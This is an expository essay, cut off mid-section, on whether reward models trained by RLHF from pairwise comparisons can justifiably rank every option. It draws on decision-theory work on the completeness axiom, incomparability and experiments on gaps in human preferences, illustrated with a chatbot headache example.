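# Can Learned Preference Models Rank Every Option?

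## Complete rankings, raters and preference models

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts which of two options people would prefer. The options can be anything people choose between, such as holidays, medical treatments or paragraphs of text. Researchers fit the model to comparisons people have made, then use it to rank options, usually far more of them than people compared. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the standard version to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and the statisticians Bradley and Terry in 1952, and lists psychometrics, sports and the study of voting among its uses.

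A newer use of preference models is in training language models. Many requests to a chatbot have no answer key. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on the subject gives the example of a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. People can often pick the better of two such poems without being able to write it themselves. A preference model turns many such judgements into a training signal, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

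A learned preference model can usually rank any two options, though the people whose comparisons it was trained on may not have been able to rank them. Someone may find two answers too different to rank but still pick one because the form offers only two choices. A model's ranking can therefore include much that doesn't reflect anyone's preferences, and identifying those parts takes some care.

### Ranking three answers

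Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have had a headache for three days and asks what to do. There are three draft answers. Answer A is long and careful, and covers the likely causes and the warning signs that call for urgent care. Answer B is short and kind, and a worried reader would finish it. Answer C says only that headaches are common. A rater (usually a person, but sometimes an AI model, who answers the comparison questions) reads all three.

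A rater's preference relation consists of every true statement of the form "she considers X at least as good as Y", which decision theorists write $X \succeq Y$. If $X \succeq Y$ holds and $Y \succeq X$ does not, she prefers X, written $X \succ Y$. If both hold, she is indifferent, written $X \sim Y$. If neither holds, the pair is unranked. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, start from the same four outcomes: a preference in either direction, indifference and incomparability.

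A rater's preferences are complete if, for any two options in the set, she judges one to be at least as good as the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* explains that a preference relation always ranges over a specified collection of things, so a rater whose preferences are complete over three answers may have a gap when a fourth is added. Her preferences are transitive if $X \succeq Y$ and $Y \succeq Z$ imply $X \succeq Z$. An order with both properties is a complete ranking, which may contain ties.

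If a rater puts A first, B second and C last, she has a complete ranking. If she puts A and B above C but cannot rank A against B, she has only a partial order, meaning a transitive order that may leave some pairs unranked. (Strictly, a partial order has no ties, and the general case is called a preorder.) Completeness is a substantial assumption even for three options, because only 13 of their 29 possible transitive orders, counting those with ties, are complete.

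### Equal, or impossible to compare?

A rater who says "I can't choose between A and B" may be indifferent, or she may find the answers incomparable. If she is indifferent, she thinks they are equally good, and any small improvement to one would make her prefer it. If she finds them incomparable, she neither prefers one nor thinks they are equally good.

Philosophers test whether two options are exactly equal by slightly improving one of them. In an example from Joseph Raz, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, a person must choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two careers were exactly equal, a slight improvement to the legal career, such as a little more pay, would make it better than the musical one, but to most people it still does not seem better. The same entry traces the version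 of this argument for preferences to hints in Savage's 1954 work and to an argument that Luce published in 1958 and credited to Howard Raiffa.

To apply the test to the headache example, let A+ be answer A with one confusing sentence removed. The rater prefers A+ to A, but has no preference between A and B or between A+ and B. Suppose she holds A and B equal. Then $A^+ \succeq A$ and $A \succeq B$, so transitivity gives $A^+ \succeq B$. If $B \succeq A^+$ also held, then $A \succeq B \succeq A^+$ would give $A \succeq A^+$, which contradicts her preference for A+ over A. She would therefore have to prefer A+ to B. Since she doesn't, she does not hold A and B equal.

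The argument relies on transitivity, which can fail simply because some differences are too small to notice. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences describes a row of a thousand coffee cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but anyone can tell the first from the last. Suppose a rater notices a difference in quality only when it exceeds some threshold $\delta$. Let $\delta = 1$, and put A at 0, B at 0.6 and A+ at 1.1. She notices that A+ is better than A, but notices no difference between A and B or between A+ and B. She therefore looks like someone who finds A and B incomparable, although all three sit on a single scale. A larger improvement can distinguish the two cases. If A and B lie within $\delta$ of each other, raising A by more than $2\delta$ must put it more than $\delta$ above B, where she will notice the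 difference. If she still can't rank the two after an improvement that large, the cause is something other than the threshold.

The other cause is disputed. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that such options stand in a fourth relation, "on a par", which is neither better, worse nor equal. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the test cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness in the word "better". The dispute matters less for a preference model than for ethics, because on either account the rater has no definite preference to express. On another view, also recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the options only seem incomparable because she knows too little about them. In that case, a ranking does exist, but she has not found it yet.

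### How a reward model gets its scores

The most common preference model in RLHF is a reward model, which gives each option a single numerical score and ranks options by score. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the standard procedure in three stages. Developers first train a language model on examples of good answers, then train a reward model on human comparisons, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores.

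The language model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater compares them. Raters for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. When raters also grade how strongly they prefer an answer, most developers keep only which answer was "chosen" and which was "rejected", according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

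The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top. It processes the prompt and one answer, and the extra layer turns its internal state at the end of the text into a single number $r$. The Bradley-Terry model connects these numbers to the raters' choices:

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

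Equivalently, the log-odds that a rater chooses A equal A's score minus B's. Only the difference counts, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, on average over the data, the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

Suppose the model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A 69 per cent of the time. If she chooses A, the loss is $-\log 0.69$, or about 0.37, and training widens the gap a little. If she chooses B, the loss is about 1.17 and training narrows the gap. The strength of the adjustment is proportional to the probability the model gave the answer she didn't choose, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so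 the adjustment is more than twice as strong when she makes the less expected choice.

The last stage puts the scores to work. Developers train the language model to earn a high score while paying a penalty, weighted by a number $\beta$, for drifting away from the model they started with. Raheja and Pochhi give the exact solution of this problem, and from it follows a simple rule for any two answers:

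$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \cdot e^{(r(A) - r(B))/\beta}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the trained model gives an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the starting model. With $\beta = 0.5$, the gap of 0.8 multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{1.6}$, or about 5. If the starting model gave the two answers equally often, the ideally trained model would give A about five times as often as B. The rule applies to every pair of answers the starting model could give, including pairs that a thoughtful rater would have declined to rank.

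Some methods do not use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization trains the language model directly on the comparisons. It still uses the Bradley-Terry formula and computes an implicit score for each answer from the model's probabilities, so the same points apply to it. Other models compare two answers side by side without scoring each one.

### Preferences, answers and scores

The rater's preferences, the recorded answers and the model's scores can each be complete or incomplete. The table compares all three for the headache answers, using invented scores of 1.3 for A+, 1.2 for A, 0.4 for B and −1.5 for C. The rater answered two forced-choice questions, whose only allowed answers were "the first is better" and "the second is better".

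| Pair | Rater's preference | Recorded answer | Order by score | Predicted chance of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | A | A | A | 94% |
| B and C | B | not asked | B | 87% |
| A+ and C | A+ | not asked | A+ | 94% |
| A+ and A | A+ | not asked | A+ | 52% |
| A and B | none, and not equal | A | A | 69% |
| A+ and B | none, and not equal | not asked | A+ | 71% |

The gaps in the rater's preferences are not the same as the gaps in the record of her answers. She has a clear preference between A+ and A, but the record has no answer for that pair. It does have an answer for A and B, which she cannot rank. Records normally have gaps, because a thousand answers to one prompt make 499,500 pairs, and no developer pays for that many judgements. The model still gives every answer a score, and the size of a predicted chance doesn't show which pairs the rater cannot rank. In this example,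 the model predicts a nearly even chance for a pair she finds easy and a clear favourite for a pair she cannot rank.

A reward model scores each answer with a real number. Of any two real numbers, one is at least as great as the other, so the scores rank every pair of answers. The ranking is also transitive, because "at least as great as" is transitive among real numbers. Both properties hold whatever the raters prefer. Even a reward model with random weights, not yet trained on a single comparison, ranks every possible answer to the headache question. A complete ranking from the model is therefore no evidence that the raters' preferences are complete.

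Lambert remarks that the justification for RLHF relies on a 1947 theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern. If a person's preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy two further conditions, then a utility function represents them. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, note that if preferences are incomplete, there is no function $v$ such that $x \succeq y$ exactly when $v(x) \geq v(y)$. Fitting a preference model to such a rater still returns a function. That function disagrees with the rater's preferences on at least one pair, and it does not show which.

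Could the accuracy of the model's predictions supply the missing evidence? For transitivity it can, to a degree. Four options have six pairs, each with its own probability of one option winning, and the Bradley-Terry model must produce all six from three independent score differences. Choices that run in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors, will not fit, and Fang and colleagues cite statistical tests for a property of this family. Completeness is harder to check, because every answer that a forced choice accepts ranks the pair. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the data behind AI alignment as generally of this forced kind. Where a rater can decline to rank a pair, according to Drago and colleagues, developers commonly discard the case. A model may then predict new answers very well, and its success will concern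 what people tick when they have to tick something. (A rater who picks A on Monday and B on Tuesday does give a hint, but an ambiguous one.)

Developers pool preferences from many raters, and *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that differing preferences cannot always fit into one reward function. Pooled preferences may not form a ranking even when every rater has one. Suppose three raters rank three answers in the orders 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Two of the three prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. Dong and Yu (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that no single score can be consistent with pooled preferences that form such a cycle. If the Bradley-Terry model is fitted to the raters' nine pairwise choices, with a separate score for each answer, it gives all three answers the same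 score. The result is a complete ranking, but it is a three-way tie that none of the raters holds.

For any pair in a model's ranking, we can ask whether the order matches a preference that somebody holds or would form. We need to include preferences people would form because raters see few pairs and think only briefly about those. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps in preference that a person could close in exactly one way, for instance by reflecting or learning more, from gaps that she could close in several ways and gaps that she cannot close at all. If further thought could only lead a rater to prefer A to B, a model that ranks A above B is arguably right about her, even though she hasn't formed that preference yet. If she could come to prefer either one, or could never settle on a preference, the model's order comes from something else, perhaps the form she had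 to fill in or features that A shares with answers that won other comparisons.

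## Deciding whether completeness is reasonable when the options are known

A rater may fully understand two answers and still have no preference between them, in which case more information about the answers would not help her. Since the 1940s, economists and philosophers have argued over whether people really have such gaps in their preferences and whether a reasonable person would close them. If these gaps are rare among known options, a model that ranks every pair does little harm there, but if they are common, much of its ranking doesn't reflect any preference the raters hold.

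### The axiom and its first critics

Von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose theorem turns well-behaved preferences into a utility function, adopted completeness provisionally. In a passage that Cailloux and Destercke quote, they ask readers to accept "for the moment" a person who has a clear intuition of preference between any two events. They took preference to be an immediate sensation, so they were assuming that a person has this sensation for every pair. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) opens with another passage from the same book, in which von Neumann and Morgenstern concede that it may be more realistic to allow for people who can neither state a preference nor call the two alternatives equally desirable. They also said that a theory without completeness was possible, but that utility would then need several dimensions.

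Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences, made completeness part of his first axiom. He admitted that people sometimes feel undecided in a way they would hesitate to call indifference, and he considered leaving some pairs unranked. He guessed that this would greatly weaken the theory and make it little more realistic. Part of his difficulty was telling indecision from indifference. Someone who picks A over B may prefer A, consider the two equal or have no view, and a single choice doesn't show which. The small-improvement test can in principle distinguish indifference from the lack of a preference.

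Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, granted that all the axioms misdescribe real people to some extent, but found completeness hard to accept even as an ideal of rationality. Some choices are so hypothetical that a person will never face them, and others are too complex for her to have any intuition about. "Is it rational to force decisions in such cases?" he asked. The other axioms are easier to defend as ideals. Transitivity, for example, gives someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A a reason to revise one of these conflicting preferences. But a missing preference between two options conflicts with none of her other preferences, and completeness doesn't indicate which preference to add.

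Aumann's own theory keeps the other axioms and still produces a utility function, but the function works in one direction only. If she prefers x to y, then x gets the higher number, but a higher number does not imply a preference. A reward model fitted to a person with gaps is at best a function of this kind. (One of the paper's further theorems was false as it stood. In a correction under the same title, Aumann (1964) restored it for preference orders that a finite number of linear functions define, and for orders that meet a stronger continuity condition.)

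### Does choosing reveal a preference?

The usual defence of completeness is that people do choose. Someone with two job offers and no other option signs one of the contracts. Danan (2005) explains in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that if a person's preferences are complete, her choices reveal them directly, because she considers x at least as good as y exactly when she selects x from the pair. Some economists go further and treat the choice as the preference, which makes completeness true almost by definition.

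But a person can choose an option without preferring it. Take the rater who prefers A+ to A and cannot rank B against either. If a form makes her choose, she might take A over B, later B over A+, and finally A+ over A. These choices form a cycle, although her preferences do not. Nielsen and Rigotti describe two theories of this kind, one by Mandler and one by Nishimura and Ok. In both, a person's choices are complete but may be intransitive, while the underlying preferences are transitive but may be incomplete.

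Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, treat it as a separate assumption that a person picks something from every menu. They call this assumption Decisiveness and point out that most theories build it into the definition of choice without comment. Someone who settles every hard case by tossing a coin is decisive in this sense but hasn't ranked the options in those cases.

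How much this matters depends on what the choices are used for. A shop that wants to know what its customers will buy can treat choices as preferences and be right most of the time. That isn't enough for a developer who wants a chatbot to give answers that readers would stand by. Nielsen and Rigotti argue that a choice made without a preference is a poor guide to what serves the chooser, and probably to her future choices as well. Cailloux and Destercke define preference more strictly, as an attraction that persists over a reasonable time and through irrelevant changes of context. Experiments can then refute completeness, and choices that flip when someone rewords the question are evidence against it.

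Another defence of completeness is the money-pump argument, according to which a person with gaps in her preferences could make a series of trades that leaves her with something worse than she started with. At most, that risk gives her a reason to choose carefully when she lacks a preference, but it doesn't give her the missing preference.

### When values conflict

When someone knows both options but can't rank them, the most common explanation is that she values more than one thing. A good answer about a three-day headache should be thorough, because a missed warning sign could be dangerous, and easy to read, because a worried person may give up halfway. She can rank two answers easily if one is better on both counts, but if each is better on one, she needs an exchange rate between thoroughness and ease of reading. The medical facts and her own values may not determine an exact rate. She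 may be sure only that it lies within some range, and then she will leave unranked any pair whose order depends on where in that range it lies.

When only one value counts, conflicts between values can't leave options unranked. If all that matters about two answers to a long division problem is whether they are correct, a right answer ranks above a wrong one, and otherwise the two tie. A rater who can't tell which answer is right is missing a fact that she can get by checking.

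In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) use the argument against reward learning in general. They object to the assumption in current methods that one number can represent everything a person values in an outcome, because some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. They conclude that reward models are suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale.

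The objection that people make such trade-offs every day is weaker than it looks, because their choices don't establish an exact price for something like safety. If someone buys a cheaper car with a worse safety record, the purchase shows at most that she valued the extra safety at less than the money she saved. That sets an upper limit on her price for safety, but any price below the limit is consistent with the purchase. If she bought the car without a settled view, the purchase doesn't establish even the limit.

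Some methods of decision analysis don't use an exchange rate. Cailloux and Destercke give a simplified version of one, ELECTRE III, which combines a majority rule with a veto. Suppose there are three criteria, and one option counts as at least as good as another if it scores at least as high on two of them and doesn't trail by 2 points or more on the third. Option x scores (0, 0, 2) and option y scores (1, 1, 0). Option y wins on the first two criteria but trails by 2 points on the third, so the veto applies. Option x wins on only one criterion, so it has no majority. The two options are therefore incomparable, even though the rule is fully specified and every score is known.

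Ruth Chang argues that such options are on a par rather than incomparable. Mozart was plainly more creative than a hopeless sculptor, so a composer and a sculptor can be compared. A series of small improvements could make that sculptor as good as Michelangelo. Chang holds that no single small improvement could make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Neither is more creative than the other, and they are not equal either, because a slight improvement to one would not make him the more creative. She concludes that they are on a par.

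Critics have attacked the claim about small steps, which resembles the old puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does. The philosopher John Broome develops the rival view that "better" is vague. On this view, the word can be made precise in several acceptable ways, each of which may rank the two artists, but they disagree about the ranking. In a questionnaire, the dispute mainly affects the wording, since someone who believes in parity may object to ticking a box marked "cannot compare".

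### Preference as agreement among utility functions

Broome's picture, several complete rankings that agree on some pairs and disagree on others, has a close counterpart in mathematics. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, showed what remains of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem when completeness goes. Their subject is preference among lotteries, where a lottery gives each possible prize a probability. They keep the remaining standard axioms, chiefly these:

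- Transitivity, as before.
- Independence: if she considers lottery p at least as good as q, she still does when someone mixes the same third lottery into both, in the same proportion.
- Continuity: her preferences do not jump when the probabilities change by vanishingly small amounts.

The prizes must form what mathematicians call a compact metric space, a condition that any finite list of options meets. Under these assumptions there is a set $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions such that

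$$p \succeq q \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \mathbb{E}_p[u] \geq \mathbb{E}_q[u] \ \text{ for every } u \in \mathcal{U}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_p[u]$ is the average utility of lottery p under u. She considers p at least as good as q when its average is at least as high under every function in $\mathcal{U}$. She leaves the pair unranked when some functions give p a higher average and others give q a higher one. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains a single function, her preferences are complete and the formula is the ordinary expected utility formula. Several sets can describe the same person, but they all give the same comparisons.

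Suppose we score the headache answers with two utility functions, one for thoroughness and one for ease of reading. The long answer A scores 8 for thoroughness and 3 for ease of reading, its improved version A+ scores 8 and 4, the short answer B scores 4 and 8, and C scores 1 and 2.

| Pair | Thoroughness | Ease of reading | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 8 against 1 | 3 against 2 | A |
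| B and C | 4 against 1 | 8 against 2 | B |
| A+ and C | 8 against 1 | 4 against 2 | A+ |
| A+ and A | 8 against 8 | 4 against 3 | A+ |
| A and B | 8 against 4 | 3 against 8 | none |
| A+ and B | 8 against 4 | 4 against 8 | none |

Two of the six pairs are unranked, and improving A to A+ does not change that. Tossing a coin between A and B doesn't help either, because the toss has average utilities of 6 and 5.5, which makes it incomparable with each of them. If she had considered A and B equally good, the toss would have been exactly as good as either.

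To get a single score from the two utilities, give thoroughness a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and ease of reading the rest:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot \text{thoroughness} + (1 - w) \cdot \text{ease of reading}$$

B ranks first if $w$ is below 1/2. Between 1/2 and 5/9, A+ ranks above B but A does not, and above 5/9 both versions of the long answer rank above B. All three complete rankings are consistent with the rater's four actual preferences, and nothing in those preferences favours one ranking over the others. A reward model that ranks B above or below either version of the long answer therefore settles a trade-off that she left open.

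She does not need an exact weight to rank everything. If she is sure that $w$ lies between 0.6 and 0.8, she can rank all six pairs. If she can only narrow it to between 0.52 and 0.7, she can rank A+ above B but cannot rank A against B. A rough agreement about trade-offs can therefore be enough to rank one set of options, but may not be enough once someone adds an option closer to the line.

The set of utilities can represent conflicting values, but *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2018) suggests reading it as a person's lack of confidence in her own tastes, perhaps because she hasn't had time to think them through. If so, reflection might close some gaps in her ranking. Nielsen and Rigotti also describe a related theory by Truman Bewley, in which a person has one utility function but several probability estimates, and prefers one gamble to another only if it does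 better under all of them. Those gaps come from uncertainty about the world, so better information could close them, though it wouldn't close gaps in taste.

### Do people's preferences have gaps?

In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) looked for gaps in people's preferences by letting participants pay a small amount to postpone choosing between lotteries. Someone who is indifferent between two lotteries has no reason to pay, since she loses nothing by taking either one now. Participants did postpone, and Danan and Ziegelmeyer conclude that preferences are "significantly incomplete". However, someone who pays to postpone may expect to make up her mind later, so the test finds gaps that exist at the moment of choice, including those she could later close.

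Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues applied a similar method to real goods. Participants either had to choose between headsets or could defer the choice until the end at a small cost. Nielsen and Rigotti report that 35 per cent used the option to defer, and that free choices were more consistent than forced ones.

A more direct approach is to let people say when they can't compare two options. Deparis and colleagues, whose 2012 work Cailloux and Destercke cite, studied how people behave when they can state that two options are incomparable. Nielsen and Rigotti did something similar with money and a much larger group. The 639 people in their main sample compared gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb three days later. One gamble paid $9 if the word was not a verb and $11 if it was. Another paid $14 if it was not and $2 if it was. Participants compared each of these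 with 25 gambles. In one part of the experiment, they could rank either gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or answer "I don't know". In the other part, they had to pick one.

It is hard to reward people for honestly saying "I don't know", because if the experimenter then picks a gamble at random, some participants may say it because they like the randomness. Nielsen and Rigotti told participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes from their answers, ignoring every "I don't know", and use what it learned to choose between two gambles they had not seen. Participants therefore had a reason to answer when they had a preference and to say "I don't know" when an answer would mislead the algorithm about their tastes.

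In this part, 39 per cent of participants said "I don't know" at least once, but the answer made up only about 3 per cent of all comparisons. Those who said it did so in an average of 3.3 out of 50 comparisons. They seem to have distinguished it from a tie. When a gamble was compared with itself, 93 per cent called the two the same and fewer than 1 per cent said they didn't know. Gambles that participants called tied were also more similar, on average, than those that drew an "I don't know". The average distance between the two gambles' payoffs was 4.7 for ties and 6.3 for "I don't know" answers in one set of questions, and 6.0 and 9.2 in the other.

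The experiment also suggests that people can have gaps even when they know the options fully. Participants who were unsure how likely a verb was reported gaps only slightly more often than those who were sure (43 per cent against 36). Nielsen and Rigotti then gave about 300 new people the exact odds, and 37 per cent of them still reported a gap. These people knew both the payoffs and the odds, so they had nothing left to learn about the gambles, but they lacked a settled view of how much risk they liked.

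Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that the true share of people with gaps in their preferences could be as high as 98 per cent. They get this figure by adding everyone who stated a preference in one part of the experiment and chose the other gamble in the forced part. Such reversals made up 14 per cent of the repeated choices. But ordinary carelessness could produce the same figure. If each of 45 repeated choices had an independent 14 per cent chance of reversing, only about one person in a thousand would never reverse. Better evidence for gaps is that people tended to reverse on the same pairs on which others said "I don't know", with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two sets of questions, which suggests that some comparisons are hard for nearly everyone.

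Forced choices were also less consistent, violating transitivity 4.0 per cent of the time, compared with 1.7 per cent for the strict preferences that people stated freely, or 3.3 per cent when ties are included. Tied or unranked pairs explain some of the difference. Among the forced violations, 29 per cent involved a pair that the same person had called tied or unranked, compared with 22 per cent of the transitive choices.

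Estimates of how many people have gaps in their preferences vary widely with the method. According to Nielsen and Rigotti's review, about 10 per cent of participants in early experiments by Cohen and colleagues showed indecision when answering "I do not know" meant that the experimenter would choose for them. When Cubitt and colleagues let people mark the amounts at which they were unsure, 87 per cent did so at least once. Between 50 and 75 per cent of Agranov and Ortoleva's participants chose to randomise over a range of amounts, which might reflect a gap or a taste for randomising.

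In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), Cettolin and Riedl tried to separate such explanations. In their first experiment, about half the participants made choices that do not fit models that assume both complete preferences and certainty independence, which requires that mixing the same sure amount into two gambles leave their order unchanged. Either assumption might be wrong, so they designed a second task to find out which. About half of those participants behaved as a version of Bewley's theory predicts, and Cettolin and Riedl rule out mistakes and several other explanations. But their gambles had uncertain odds, so their result is weaker evidence about fully known options than the experiment with exact odds.

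Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, gives more support to completeness, at least for familiar goods. The study offered 138 people 50 menus drawn from six pairs of gift cards for familiar shops, cafés and restaurants, and let them choose as many pairs from each menu as they liked. For 100 of them, a complete ranking fitted the choices after dropping at most 15 of the 50, and 83 of those 100 had at least one tie. However, that allowance for error is generous, and participants had no separate way to say that they could not compare two options. Someone who could not rank two pairs of cards might well have chosen both, which would count as a tie.

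Dohmen and Gerasimou showed 308 participants in Britain and Germany 15 menus of lotteries five times each, and let them defer a decision at a small expected cost. Participants seldom deferred, and when they did, it was mostly at menus where the lotteries were complicated or none was clearly the best. By the final round, 57.5 per cent made choices consistent with a complete and transitive ranking without ties, nearly twice the share in the first round, even though they received no feedback between rounds. Practice evidently makes people more consistent, but it is less clear whether the participants were discovering preferences they already had or had settled on a rule of thumb, such as taking the safer lottery.

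*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), a study of choice under uncertainty, reports incompleteness and intransitivity in the same data. The multi-utility theorem drops completeness but keeps transitivity, so it cannot fully describe people who violate both. Theoretical models that relax both exist, but according to the study, nobody has yet tested one against data in the form that the standard theories of risk and uncertainty share.

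For simple money gambles, completeness is a fair approximation for most pairs, and Nielsen and Rigotti say that forced choices probably come close to people's tastes there. It would be a mistake to apply the 3 per cent figure to chatbot answers, because a gamble in their experiment has two payoffs in the same currency, while written answers can differ in accuracy, tone, length and caution all at once. They found many more gaps in a harder version, where 76 per cent of 200 people said "I don't know" at least once. But that version hid some of the payoffs, so it mixes difficulty with missing information and cannot show how often people fail to rank complicated options they fully know.

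### When to assume completeness

Before collecting any comparisons, a developer can check a planned set of options and questions against these arguments and results. Completeness is a reasonable assumption when:

- Raters judge by one standard, or roughly agree on how much of one quality makes up for another. In the headache example, a weight anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8 ranked every pair.
- One option is at least as good on every count and better on some. When a gamble paid more whatever the word of the day, Nielsen and Rigotti's participants preferred it 89 per cent of the time.
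- The question has an answer that someone can check, and correctness is all that matters. A rater who cannot rank two answers is then missing a fact.
- Raters know the options well and have made similar choices before. Dohmen and Gerasimou's participants grew more consistent with repetition, although consistency alone does not prove that a preference was there from the start.

It is a poor assumption when:

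- Each option is far better than the other on a different value. Reported gaps were most common between dissimilar gambles, and under a veto rule a large enough shortfall on one criterion blocks the comparison altogether.
- A clear improvement to one option still leaves raters undecided. They are then unlikely to hold the two equal, and a score that separates them is choosing a trade-off on their behalf.
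- Raters would pay, or wait, to avoid choosing. Danan and Ziegelmeyer's design relies on the fact that nobody has a reason to do this for a tie.
- The task is so broad that raters have no settled view of which values should count for more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would limit reward models to narrower tasks for this reason.
- The choice is too hypothetical or too complex for a rater to have any intuition about it, as in the cases that led Aumann to doubt the axiom.

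## Deciding what can be ranked when the options are not fully known

Raters often compare options they only partly understand. A rater may read medical advice without knowing whether it would work, and she may not think of better advice. Blume and colleagues give several ordinary reasons why a comparison can fail, including unclear properties of the options, too little time to think and an incomplete list of options.

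Completeness always refers to a stated set of options, so what it demands depends on what the rater doesn't know. There are three cases:

- **She has a description of the option but is unsure what would follow from it.** An answer recommends a painkiller, and she can't tell whether it would help. Completeness must then cover options with uncertain results as well as the results themselves.
- **She could imagine the option but has never considered it.** It hasn't occurred to her that a faulty boiler can fill a room with carbon monoxide and cause a headache, although she knows about boilers and poisonous gases. Her preferences may be complete over the answers she has considered. Over all the answers she could understand, completeness requires that she would rank this one too if somebody showed it to her.
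- **She lacks the concepts to imagine it.** A doctor in 1700 had no concept of carbon monoxide. His preferences could be complete over everything he could describe and still not cover an answer about it.

Probability can describe a rater's uncertainty about which of several causes on her list is the real one. But Svetlova and van Elst (2014) point out in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics* that it cannot account for a cause missing from the list, because a surprise is by definition not on the list when she chooses.

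### Uncertain consequences

Decision theorists call the possible facts "states", and an option whose outcome depends on the state an "act". Suppose the person with the headache has been taking painkillers every day. The pills may be causing the headache, which is a recognised condition. One answer, Stop, is to give up the pills, and another, Continue, is to keep taking them. Let $p$ be the probability that the pills are the cause, and give relief a utility of 1 and no relief a utility of 0.

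| Answer | Pills are the cause | Pills are not the cause | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | relief | no relief | $p$ |
| Continue | no relief | relief | $1 - p$ |

The rater ranks the outcomes completely, since there are only two and she prefers relief to no relief. But she is sure only that $p$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Bewley's rule allows her to prefer one answer only if it has a higher average utility across that whole range. At $p = 0.4$, Stop has an average utility of 0.4 and Continue has 0.6. At $p = 0.6$, the figures are reversed, so she leaves the two answers unranked.

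The average utility of Stop minus that of Continue is $2p - 1$, which ranges from −0.2 to 0.2. If someone rewrites Stop so that it is worth 0.1 more whatever the cause of the headaches, she still can't rank the pair. She will prefer Stop only once the improvement exceeds 0.2. She will also prefer Stop, without any improvement, if she learns that the headaches began after months of daily pills and moves her range for $p$ to between 0.55 and 0.75.

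Svetlova and van Elst illustrate such ranges with two coins. Extensive tests have shown that one coin is fair, and nobody has tested the other. A person using single probabilities would give both coins a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. Giving the untested coin a range of 45 to 55 per cent also shows how little the person knows about it.

Some rules turn a range of probabilities into a complete ranking. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, for example, ranks each act by its lowest average utility over that range. Stop and Continue both have a minimum of 0.4, so they tie, and even a slight improvement to either breaks the tie. But this ranking depends on extreme caution, an attitude that isn't part of the rater's beliefs and that she may not share.

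Attributing the whole gap to beliefs can also be wrong. Blume and colleagues give an example with the same structure as Stop and Continue, but add a third outcome that the person considers exactly as good as one of the two bets. In the headache case, this could be partial relief, judged exactly as good as Stop. Partial relief would then need a utility of 0.4 when $p$ is 0.4 and of 0.6 when $p$ is 0.6, but a single utility function can give it only one value. Her preferences are still consistent, but representing them requires a range of utilities as well as a range of probabilities.

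Completeness over acts requires far more comparisons than completeness over outcomes. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 states, and even with two outcomes there are $2^{1024}$ acts. Blume and colleagues cite the size of such sets, which may contain acts that a person will never consider, as one reason not to require completeness.

### Keeping options open

A person who doesn't yet know what she will want can still have preferences about how much choice to keep. In David Kreps's 1979 theory of these preferences, she ranks menus, which are sets of options she will choose from later. If she had a single known ranking of the options, a menu would be exactly as good as its best item, so a menu of two items could never be better than the better one alone. Many people nevertheless prefer to keep both options available.

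Kreps explains this preference for flexibility by letting her foresee several tastes that she might turn out to have. The value of a menu $M$ is

$$V(M) = \sum_s \max_{x \in M} u_s(x)$$

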